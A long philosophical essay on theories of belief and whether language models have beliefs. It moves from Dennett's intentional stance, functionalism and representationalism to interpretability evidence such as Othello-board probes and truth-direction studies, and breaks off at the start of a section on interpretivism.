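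In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denies that his theory ascribes beliefs to telephones and light switches. It ascribes them only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way, which sometimes includes thermostats. If you tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child knows what will happen next. McCarthy compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, although nobody would have invented numbers just to count collections that small. His reply answers the complaint that the theory implies that minds are everywhere. But 0 and 1 obey the same arithmetic as larger numbers, and Searle could fairly ask what comparable feature thermostats share with children.

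Searle's alternative depends on intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something. He distinguishes three kinds, which are intrinsic, derived and as-if (Jafarov 2019). A thought about Paris has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about Paris without anyone having to interpret it. The word "Paris" on a postcard has derived intentionality, because on Searle's view the meaning of words rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind (*Speech acts and intentionality*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An automatic door that "knows" when to open has only as-if intentionality, meaning that we talk as if it had intentionality when it has none. Searle thinks we naturally talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

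Searle argues that the difference between the mental and the non-mental cannot depend on the observer, or people would be free to treat hurricanes as having minds and each other as having none. An instrumentalist can answer that people who did this would predict both hurricanes and each other very badly. That would not satisfy Searle, because he wants a difference in the things themselves. He finds it in the causal powers of brains. Other materials might turn out to share these powers, but he holds that no program can supply them merely by running.

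### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's work offers another way to distinguish people from thermostats, by how much we gain from treating them as believers. His standard example is a chess-playing computer. Suppose you leave your queen where the computer's bishop can capture it without being recaptured, and you want to predict the computer's next move.

Taking the physical stance would mean calculating the answer from the state of every component and the laws of physics, and there are far too many components for that. Dennett's early paper *Intentional Systems* notes that we generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

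From the design stance, you predict the machine's move from what you know about its program. If the program examines every line of play four moves deep, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board and picks the line with the best total, you can work through the same steps on paper. Your prediction will be right provided the machine runs as its programmers intended. But you need to know the program, and the calculation may take weeks.

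From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer knows the rules and the position, wants to checkmate you, and will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and that desire, so you predict that it will take the queen. This takes a second or two and works on programs whose code you have never seen. Zawidzki (2026) observes in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* that we typically do this when we play against a computer. The intentional stance is also the riskiest of the three, because a badly written program might overlook the queen. Dennett estimates that in ordinary positions it usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. When the stances disagree, the physical stance's prediction takes precedence, but the calculations it requires are usually impractical.

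The alternatives to the intentional stance are less useful for predicting a language model than for predicting a chess program. Nobody can do the arithmetic by hand, and the design stance helps less because the model's weights come from training and no programmer wrote a procedure for choosing its answers. But the intentional stance is also harder to apply, because a chatbot lacks a chess program's single obvious goal. Someone who assumes that a chatbot always wants to state what it believes will predict badly when a user asks it for a villain's speech.

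Critics understandably called Dennett an instrumentalist. *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University teaching page, cites the philosopher Stephen Stich's gloss that a thing is an intentional system as long as assuming it will act rationally gives us useful predictions about it. The page adds that whether the system "really" has beliefs is not the issue. This position is very close to the instrumentalist's rule.

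Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a point that may lie in the empty space between the legs, but if you know where it is, you can tell whether the chair will tip over. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful simplifications but strictly false, because the earth and the moon are not really point masses. Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied that anyone can define a point, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. We take centres of gravity more seriously than this because they help us to represent real forces. The question is then whether beliefs help us to represent anything real.

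### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* starts with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. The dots alternate in blocks of ten black and ten white, so that each picture shows five black squares. A program then changes some of the dots at random. The simplest way to send such a picture is to report the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett calls this the bit map. Borrowing a definition of randomness from Gregory Chaitin, he counts the dots as random if no shorter message would reproduce them exactly. The dots contain a real pattern if a shorter message exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

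A spoiled picture can pass this test, because one can send the rule for the blocks followed by the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions stops being worthwhile once there are about ninety of them. A cleverer code does better. If each dot has a probability *p* of having changed colour, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

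| Share of dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving on the 900-bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 92% |
| 10% | 422 | 53% |
| 25% | 730 | 19% |
| 33% | 823 | 9% |
| 50% | 900 | none |

Stating the rule for the blocks takes a few more bits. Mentioning the blocks still shortens the message by nearly a fifth when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, the blocks have disappeared. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse on image files of 65 kilobytes. The cleanest image compressed to 1 kilobyte, and the noisiest did not compress at all. Likewise, belief ascriptions can be wrong fairly often and still describe something that is there.

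Dennett's next example is a chess player built in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. This rule determines everything that happens. Yet some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and one can predict where a glider will be without working through the cells, provided nothing gets in its way. A large enough arrangement can carry out any computation, including playing chess. To predict its moves, an observer who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while one who recognised the chess player could instead work out White's best move. Nothing in the grid is hidden, so the second observer has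 recognised a pattern in the cells rather than guessed at an inner ingredient that the first one missed.

McCarthy had used the same grid twelve years earlier. He imagined robots that were built out of its cells and knew its physics and starting position completely. They could simulate their world only more slowly than it ran, so they could never catch up with the present. McCarthy suggested, without claiming to prove it, that even with complete knowledge of the physics, a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

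This view goes beyond plain instrumentalism in two ways. First, whether a description is shorter than the bit map doesn't depend on whether anybody likes using it. Dennett contrasts belief talk with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system for describing people, but whose patterns nobody has got rich by betting on. Second, he thinks that someone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause, whereas an instrumentalist needn't say that beliefs cause anything. For example, a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will presumably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what readers take it to mean will affect the crowd more than changing the lettering.

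Dennett allows two conflicting patterns to be equally real. Brown and Jones each have an account of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, perhaps even about whether she will take her own life. If she does, and Jones predicted that she wouldn't, he can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order in a restaurant. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them is then a practical one, which puts him close to instrumentalism on this point. The philosopher Donald Davidson, by contrast, compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature without really disagreeing.

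The compression test also applies to patterns of every sort, so passing it isn't enough to show that a pattern is one of belief. The black squares pass, but nobody thinks that the picture believes anything. A thermostat's behaviour compresses well too, but "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is as short as any description that mentions beliefs. Ascribing beliefs has to simplify description or prediction more than plainer terms do, and with people it seems to. By ascribing beliefs, we can easily predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at them, whereas trying to predict this by tracing the light to the eye and the signals through the nerves is hopeless.

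"She sees the brick coming" is a short message only for a reader who already knows how people with beliefs and desires behave, and that knowledge ought to count towards the message's length. We use the same knowledge in everything we predict about one another, so it probably adds little to the length of each prediction. For a system that we describe in this way only once or twice, it could add more length than the belief description removes.

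Dennett's name for his position, "mild realism", therefore seems fair for his view that belief talk in general gets something right about people. It is harder to apply to particular beliefs where good interpretations conflict. Dennett ends by leaving the choice between "realism" and "instrumentalism" to anyone who still finds the words illuminating. Zawidzki reads him as more of a realist than this suggests, because Dennett also explains why the pattern exists. Natural selection tends to produce well-designed creatures, and these mostly do what would be rational without needing the rules of rationality written inside them, just as birds' wings conform to the laws of aerodynamics without containing them. The programmers' work explains the pattern in a chess computer, and training presumably explains it in a language model.

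### Useful fictions and unreal beliefs

Mental fictionalism is another way to deny that beliefs are fully real. *Unreal Beliefs* (Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, 2026) describes it as the view that talk about belief is a useful fiction. Adam Toon is among its defenders. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street is right about the stories, though no such man ever lived there. On Toon's version, "Ann believes that it is raining" is similarly right within a shared pretence that people have something like sentences or pictures in their heads. A plain instrumentalist says only that belief talk need not be true to be useful, while a fictionalist also explains what speakers are doing when they use it. Fictionalism can also explain how an ascription can be mistaken, just as it is a mistake to say that Holmes lives in Paris.

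Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report an objection to treating belief as a fiction. Treating one sentence as fiction and another as fact seems to require pretending the first and believing the second. If belief is itself a fiction, the fictionalist can no longer draw this contrast. One possible reply is that the contrast lies in what people do. For example, readers of a ghost story don't move out of their houses. But then the fictionalist has to describe believing in terms of behaviour, and faces the behaviourist's difficulties again. Plain instrumentalism has a similar problem, because to predict something is to form an expectation, which looks like a belief about the future.

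The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko avoids this problem by accepting that beliefs exist and that many ascriptions of them are true. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (2026), he denies that beliefs are real, by which he means that they form a natural kind. The members of a natural kind share more than the feature that defines them, so we can learn about the rest by studying some of them. Predators are probably a natural kind, since animals that hunt other animals apparently have many other things in common. Valves are not, because there are many types of valve and they share little except being valves. Posłajko's closest comparison for beliefs is heads of state. They certainly exist, and diplomats have good reasons to treat them as a group, but a ceremonial president and a near-dictator have little in common beyond the title.

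Posłajko thinks beliefs resemble heads of state because so little follows from having one. In an example he takes from the philosopher Crispin Wright, someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may happily go in because they like cold water. People with this belief may share little more than a readiness to say that the sea is cold, or to nod when somebody else does. Posłajko accepts that evidence could prove him wrong, but thinks realists have to supply it and have not done so.

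Set beside plain instrumentalism, this is almost the reverse position. Instrumentalists value belief ascriptions for their predictions and don't require them to be true. Posłajko counts many of them as true and doubts that stating them explicitly adds much to our predictions. He suggests that we anticipate one another mainly through skills that do not involve ascribing beliefs, and that our talk of beliefs is a crude summary of the results. He would have us stop treating beliefs as causes and use the ascriptions to say which reasons justified what somebody did. (He does not conclude that any robot with roughly the right behaviour is a believer.)

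Zawidzki finds it hard to see why people would rely so heavily on a category that predicted nothing. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect does and does not believe. Money also depends on people's attitudes, and economists make surprising and reliable predictions about it. The detective is a good example because an unspoken skill would not account for such explicit planning. But the detective succeeds by combining one of the suspect's beliefs with a lot of other information, such as what the suspect wants and fears. This success doesn't show that everyone who shares the belief has anything else in common, as a natural kind would require. Ascriptions of belief can therefore describe a real pattern by Dennett's test even if beliefs fail Posłajko's.

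## Functionalism: belief as an inner causal role

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that a state counts as the belief that it is raining because of its causes and effects. But they include causes and effects inside the believer, such as the further belief that the washing is getting wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), what matters on this view is a state's role in the whole system, whatever the state is made of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that many cognitive scientists and philosophers accept some form of functionalism about belief.

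In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block uses a drinks machine to show how a role can define an inner state. The machine sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel goes in** | Gives nothing and switches to S₂ | Gives a Coke and switches to S₁ |
| **Dime goes in** | Gives a Coke and stays in S₁ | Gives a Coke and a nickel and switches to S₁ |

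We know nothing about S₁ and S₂ except what is in the table. They might be two positions of a lever or two charges in a circuit. Nobody thinks the machine wants a nickel when it is in S₂, but functionalists think that beliefs and desires are states of this sort, defined by a far more complicated table.

A behaviourist could describe the machine by listing what it gives out after each sequence of coins, without mentioning S₁ and S₂. A second machine could store this list, record every coin and look up what to do. The two machines would behave identically, so a behaviourist has to treat them alike, but a functionalist can point to the difference in their inner states. Functionalists hope to distinguish Block's lookup-table machine from a person in the same way.

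Functionalism also allows mental states to be causes. Unlike a behaviourist, a functionalist can say that Brad's jealousy is an inner state that causes his outbursts. Beliefs do seem to have effects of their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research in which smokers' belief that they were getting nicotine did more to reduce their cravings than the nicotine did.

### Defining belief and desire together

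The behaviourist's definition of Ann's belief that it is raining had to mention her wish to stay dry, and the definition of the wish had to mention the belief. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis explains how to define both at once. He begins with a detective who has assembled everyone in the drawing room of a country house. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they understand all the other words, and they learn who X is supposed to be from what X does in the story. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

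The detective could have left out the names and begun, "There are three people such that the first was once Body's partner..." Lewis calls this version the Ramsey sentence of the story, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He suggests that "belief" and "desire" work like X and Y. Their story is everything we know from common sense about how mental states depend on what happens to people, on each other, and on what people do. That story is very long, but three of its clauses are enough for Ann's case.

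1. Start with a theory that uses both mental terms. Rain falling in front of Ann's open eyes tends to cause *the belief that it is raining*. Getting soaked tends to cause *the wish to stay dry*. *The belief that it is raining* and *the wish to stay dry* together tend to cause Ann to take an umbrella when she goes out.

2. Replace both mental terms with variables, everywhere and at the same time. Rain falling in front of Ann's open eyes tends to cause *x*. Getting soaked tends to cause *y*. *x* and *y* together tend to cause Ann to take an umbrella when she goes out. Call all of this T(*x*, *y*).

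3. Add that there are such states. This gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃*x* ∃*y* T(*x*, *y*), which means "there are states *x* and *y* such that T(*x*, *y*)".

4. Define each mental state by its place in the pattern.

   Ann believes that it is raining = ∃*x* ∃*y* [T(*x*, *y*) and Ann is in *x*]

   Ann wants to stay dry = ∃*x* ∃*y* [T(*x*, *y*) and Ann is in *y*]

The right-hand sides mention rain, eyes, umbrellas, causes and two states of some unspecified kind, but they contain no mental words. (Lewis adds that exactly one pair of states must fit, just as the detective's story must fit only one trio.)

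The functionalist's definitions avoid the behaviourist's circle because they use more of the theory. The behaviourist took both definitions from the third clause, rearranging it once to isolate the belief and once to isolate the wish. That is like having only the equation *x* + *y* = 10. We can work out that *x* is 10 − *y* and that *y* is 10 − *x*, but substituting one into the other doesn't give us either value. If we also know that *x* − *y* = 4, then *x* must be 7 and *y* must be 3. The clauses about rain and soaking add the missing information, as the second equation does. Without them, the belief and the wish could swap places and the theory would be just as true, so it could not distinguish them. Block points out a similar case in physics, where protons and antiprotons play mirror-image roles, so this method would give them the same definition even though they annihilate each other.

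Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, so the method doesn't need a separate variable for each of a person's many beliefs. The theory can then contain general clauses about what people do when they have a given belief and a given desire.

Common sense can also be wrong in places. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, we can still tell who Y is. But if nobody did anything like what the story describes, there is no X, Y or Z. Similarly, Lewis holds that the mental terms "stand or fall together", so if nothing in us comes close to playing the roles that common sense describes, nobody believes or wants anything.

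A short theory wrongly counts some simple devices as believers. Imagine an umbrella stand in which a rain detector turns on one switch and a damp detector turns on another. When both switches are on and the front door opens, an arm hands over an umbrella. If we count the detectors as eyes and skin, the first switch satisfies our definition of believing that it is raining. Block makes the same point about pain with a machine that has artificial skin, a brow to wrinkle and a tape recording of "ouch". A functionalist will reply that the theory needs more clauses, because the switch does not lead the stand to expect wet streets and the stand cannot be persuaded that it is wrong. Functionalism depends on the unproven assumption that some long enough theory would fit all believers and nothing else.

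### Roles, realizers and whose theory to use

Lewis's earlier paper *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) uses a combination lock to illustrate the difference between a role and its realizer, the thing that plays the role. A combination lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the right combination typically causes and that typically lets the lock open when someone gently pulls it. Having that cause and that effect is the role. If we take the lock apart, we may find a row of discs whose slots line up when the combination is set. The alignment of the slots is then the realizer. In another lock it might be the position of a magnet.

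Lewis identifies a belief with its realizer, the state that plays the belief's causal role. If a certain brain state plays the role of the belief that it is raining in human beings, then in human beings the belief is that brain state. Other functionalists say that believing is having some state or other that plays the role, so Ann and a robot could share a belief in the fullest sense. Their version makes it harder to see how beliefs cause anything. The aligned slots let the lock open, but it would be odd to add that the lock also opened because it had some state that lets it open. The choice between the versions matters little for ascribing beliefs, since on both Ann and the robot each need something that plays the role.

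The source of the roles matters more. Analytic functionalists, including Lewis, take them from common sense, specifically from platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Psychofunctionalists take them from cognitive science, which may describe how people store and revise beliefs in ways that are not part of common sense. Block prefers psychofunctionalism and supports it with a thought experiment. Technicians remove people's brains for a few days to clean them, keeping them connected to their bodies by radio. While one brain is out, an accident destroys its body. Somebody connects the brain to new sense organs, but not to anything it can move. None of the platitudes about what believers do are now true of it, though it presumably still has most of its beliefs. A psychofunctionalist can count nerve signals as the outputs, and these signals might be much the same as before.

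### Letting in too much or shutting out too much

Block argues that every version of functionalism either ascribes mental states to things that have none, which he calls liberalism, or denies them to things that have them, which he calls chauvinism.

Block's example of liberalism is the nation of China. He imagines that its government agrees to imitate a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one simple job. For example, when the satellites display the letter G and signal 17 comes in, one citizen sends out signal 191 and changes the letter to M. The citizens communicate with each other and with an artificial body, and together they carry out the same table of inner states as your brain. A functionalist who thinks such a table is all there is to a mind must say that the whole system has your mental states, including your headache, which Block finds absurd.

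Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that the example understates the number of people needed. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they calculated that it would take at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people to represent the complexity of a mind, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd that large. This is roughly the number of states that a system with a hundred million on-off parts can have. The reply works only if each person handles one line of the table. If each did the job of one brain cell, about 86 billion people would be enough. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson grant that the story is wildly unrealistic but insist that it is intelligible. They argue that if the system really would lack mental states like ours, just about every variety of functionalism is false.

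The case against functionalism is much stronger for pain than for belief, as Block makes clear. It seems possible that grass looks to you the way fire hydrants look to me, even though we both call grass green and behave exactly alike. The same doesn't seem possible for beliefs. If one person believes that *p* is true and *q* is false, and another believes the reverse, the difference will surely show up somewhere. Block even accepts that a crowd that carried out human psychology in detail would have some mental states. If remembering something turns out to be storing a sentence-like object, and somebody in the crowd has stored that object, we may have reason to say that the crowd as a whole remembers.

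Chauvinism is the greater danger for belief. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them, and read each other's novels and scientific journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. For example, Martians calculate some things that we memorise, and rely on innate abilities for some things that we learn. If beliefs are whatever plays the roles described in *human* psychology, Martians have no beliefs, not even in their own scientific results. Block thinks this would be crude prejudice. A psychology that covered all minds would solve the problem, but he doubts that we can know whether there is one.

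Describing inputs and outputs raises a similar difficulty. If we describe them as nerve signals, we exclude everything without nerves from having beliefs. If we describe them only as "input 1" and "output 1", a rich enough sheikh could arrange the economy of Bolivia so that its credits and debits followed the same pattern as his mind, and functionalism would imply that the economy had his beliefs.

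Language models are in much the same position as the Martians. If we take the roles from human cognitive science, a language model almost certainly has no beliefs, because it does not learn, remember or perceive as we do. If we take them from common sense, its chances are better, but the platitudes about rain involve eyes and umbrellas. We could count text as both input and output, which seems reasonable for something that can read a weather report and advise someone to take an umbrella. But this also moves us slightly closer to defining inputs and outputs so loosely that Bolivia's economy could have beliefs.

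Functionalists also have to decide what counts as a single inner state. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines a computer that controls a body using Block's table, stored as spreadsheets in which each entry also determines which sheet the computer opens next. No cell stands for rain, but we could group together all the sheets that are open when the body behaves like that of someone who believes it is raining. If "having one of those sheets open" counts as a state, it may well play the role of the belief, and functionalism would then agree with behaviourism about the table. Pelczar would not object, since he argues that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters for thought, and he counts Lewis as an earlier defender of that kind of view. Functionalists who want to exclude the table need a stricter account of what counts as an inner state.

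### Representationalism

Representationalists add that believing that it is raining requires an inner state that stands for the proposition that it is raining and that the believer uses in the right way. Most are also functionalists, because they take "the right way" to be a causal role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory of this kind, which they call psychofunctional and representational. On their view, beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relations these are.

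"Structured" means that the representation has parts, as a sentence has words. Fodor argued that thought must have such parts, because anyone who can think that Ann pushed Bob can also think that Bob pushed Ann. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, but it would be a strange coincidence if each were a separate, unstructured state. The spreadsheets have nothing like this structure.

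Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue against Schwitzgebel, who holds in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with that belief. Representationalists think this is like identifying measles with the rash, because the dispositions are real but are effects of a stored representation, and they think psychologists should study the representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory depends on psychologists finding laws that hold for beliefs in general, and Posłajko doubts that they will. A dispositionalist can also grant that stored representations produce the dispositions in humans but deny that every believer has to be built that way, and the Martian example supports that denial.

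### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can test for inner roles much more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can read and change any number in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use this kind of evidence to argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation.

| Condition on an inner state | Evidence from language models |
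|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | A separate program can read the position on a game board from a model's inner activity |
| It affects what the system does | Changing that activity changes the model's moves |
| It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning | Models combine separately stored facts to answer a question |
| Its relations to other inner states mirror relations in the world | Given colour codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could work out codes for shades of blue |
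| A process of selection produced it | Training keeps the settings that improve the model's predictions |

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a probe, a separate program that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone proves little about the model, because the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and worked out the board itself. So the researchers altered the activations as if a piece had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board.

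More recent work has traced how inner states affect one another, which is closer to what a functionalist is looking for. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues followed the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turned particular inputs into outputs. When it wrote verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that led up to them. The same features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the concept into words. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles (2026), language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. They think this method partly avoids the problem with probes. That seems too generous, because an oracle might also work out things the model it examines never uses, so altering the activations remains the better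 test.

Some of the evidence is less favourable. J. Lin and colleagues (2024) suggest that the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules as well as on a representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that models that did well on ordinary tests could differ in how coherent their inner maps were. A model may also learn that A is B but fail to state that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complicated and dependent on context.

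A sceptic may object that a state inside a model trained only on text cannot be about rain, since rain has never affected the model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that rain caused people to write about rain, and their writing shaped the model. They add that representation does not always need a direct causal link. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

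They don't conclude that language models have beliefs, however, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they consider it an open question whether the models have these. Coding agents provide some evidence that they do. These agents break a task into steps, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails, which is natural to explain by beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But users set the agents' goals, sessions start afresh, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than one set of aims. (Some products now keep notes between sessions, which weakens the point about fresh starts.) The most serious problem, they think, is that small changes in wording can change what a model does. One could treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, or suppose that a steady goal, such as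 pleasing the user, explains the variation. Both suggestions need testing. The second is particularly risky, because almost any inconsistency could then be attributed to insincerity.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A representation of a game board is not necessarily a belief, since a person can picture a board without believing that the pieces are arranged that way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for a way a model might mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark to determine its output. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

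*Accuracy* requires that the marks are mostly right where the model should know the truth. To test this, researchers need a set of settled facts and falsehoods. But settled facts have other things in common, such as being easy to check online, and a probe may have found one of those instead of truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was over 80% accurate on one set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" in them, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

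*Coherence* requires that the marks fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not mark it as both even and odd. Coherence isn't enough either, since marks that tracked what most Westerners believe might also be coherent. A probe that Burns and colleagues built around coherence also proved fragile.

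*Uniformity* requires the network to mark truth in the same way for cities, numbers and every other subject. To show this, a probe trained on one subject must work on others. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence against uniformity, because the direction in the network that separated true from false differed between plain and negated statements even when both were about cities.

*Use* requires that the marks affect the output in the way that beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example similar to Ann's. A model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. Suppose researchers find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it from true towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark. This experiment is imagined, but Marks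 and Tegmark ran a real one in which they altered the supposed truth marks and checked how the model then judged whether statements were true. General tests are harder because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims, and a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest person does but uses them differently.

These conditions match Lewis's method well. Accuracy concerns how the world produces the state, coherence concerns how the state relates to other inner states, and use concerns what it leads to. Uniformity corresponds to his suggestion that belief is one relation to many propositions. As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that any representation in a language model meets all four conditions, and in 2026 Goldstein and Levinstein still treat the matter as unsettled.

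### Why this is not behaviourism

Suppose researchers did find such a representation and concluded that the model believes umbrellas keep people dry. Their claim would be about a state inside the model, so they would not be behaviourists. The claim could be false even if everything the model did and would do supported it, for instance if its answers came from a giant lookup table.

A behaviourist might say that the umbrella experiment only reveals one more disposition, to recommend a newspaper when somebody alters a certain activation. But this is a disposition to react to a change in a particular inner state. Two systems that would respond identically to every possible prompt could respond differently to that change, and according to behaviourism this difference doesn't affect what they believe.

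The charge of instrumentalism is harder to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity because it makes a representation useful to us, and they think that if no representation met their conditions, describing language models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Someone who thought only usefulness mattered would still be an instrumentalist, even after examining the model's internals. A functionalist has to add that the state plays the role of a belief, whether or not we can find it or gain anything from knowing about it.

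That could turn out to be false even if the experiments go well. Lewis's method defines belief and desire together, and part of the role of a belief is to combine with desires. If nothing in a language model plays the role of desire, then strictly nothing in it plays the role of belief either, however accurate and coherent its marks for truth are. So the open question about action is also a question about belief. A functionalist could answer that the fit need only be close enough, as with the detective who got the time wrong by twenty minutes. But Lewis admits that "close enough" is hard to analyse, and a missing desire would be a larger mismatch than the detective's error.

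The role might also have no single occupant. If a model tracks truth in one way for cities, in another for numbers and in a third for sentences containing "not", we would be like a detective who discovers that thirty people each did a small part of what X was supposed to have done.

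## Interpretivism: belief as what the best interpretation ascribes

Interpretivists hold that a system believes that it is raining if the best interpretation of the whole system ascribes that belief to it, however the system is arranged internally. A language model could therefore have a single belief even if thirty mechanisms together played the role of that belief. Interpretivists must explain what makes one interpretation better than another. The two best-known explanations come from Davidson and Lewis, who each imagined somebody trying to understand a stranger from scratch.

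### Davidson's radical interpreter

In his 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson considers a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". Someone who knows no German wants to find out what he means and what he believes. She could guess the meaning of the sentence if she knew he was expressing a belief that it was raining, and she could work out the belief if she knew the meaning, but she knows neither.

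Davidson's interpreter starts by noticing which sentences Kurt holds true, which she can do before she knows what he believes or what his words mean. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. Other people in his community also tend to hold it true when it is raining near them and to reject it when it isn't. So she supposes that the sentence is true when it is raining near the speaker. She does the same for many other sentences and looks for a way to build their meanings out of the meanings of words.

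The same observations would fit the hypothesis that "Es regnet" means it is dry and that Germans are always wrong about the weather. The interpreter rules this out by following the principle of charity, which is to interpret people as consistent and mostly right by her own standards. Davidson thought she had to interpret people this way, because otherwise she would have no evidence about meaning, and because somebody who was wrong about nearly everything to do with rain would not have beliefs about rain in the first place.

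Charity still allows for mistakes. In another of Davidson's examples, your companion watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands, so he may have misjudged its position, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, the second explanation is better, and you should credit him with a true belief and an unusual use of the word.

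In later work, Davidson added desires to the beliefs and meanings that the interpreter works out together. She starts from which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, and uses decision theory to separate these preferences into degrees of belief and strengths of desire. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Davidson's claim that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs.

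### Lewis's constraints

Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. His stranger is called Karl, and his interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including the facts about his brain. Lewis was not describing a method that anybody could use. He wanted to know how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean, and he proposed six constraints on the answer:

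- Karl believes what someone with his history of evidence and training ought to believe.
- His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- His speech fits a convention of speaking truthfully in his language and trusting others to do so.
- The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
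- His beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The first constraint, Lewis's version of charity, improves on a rule that simply counts true beliefs. If everyone in Karl's village has always told him that thunder curdles milk, he ought to believe it, even though it is false. An interpretation that didn't attribute this belief to him would portray him as unreasonable.

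### One umbrella, two interpretations

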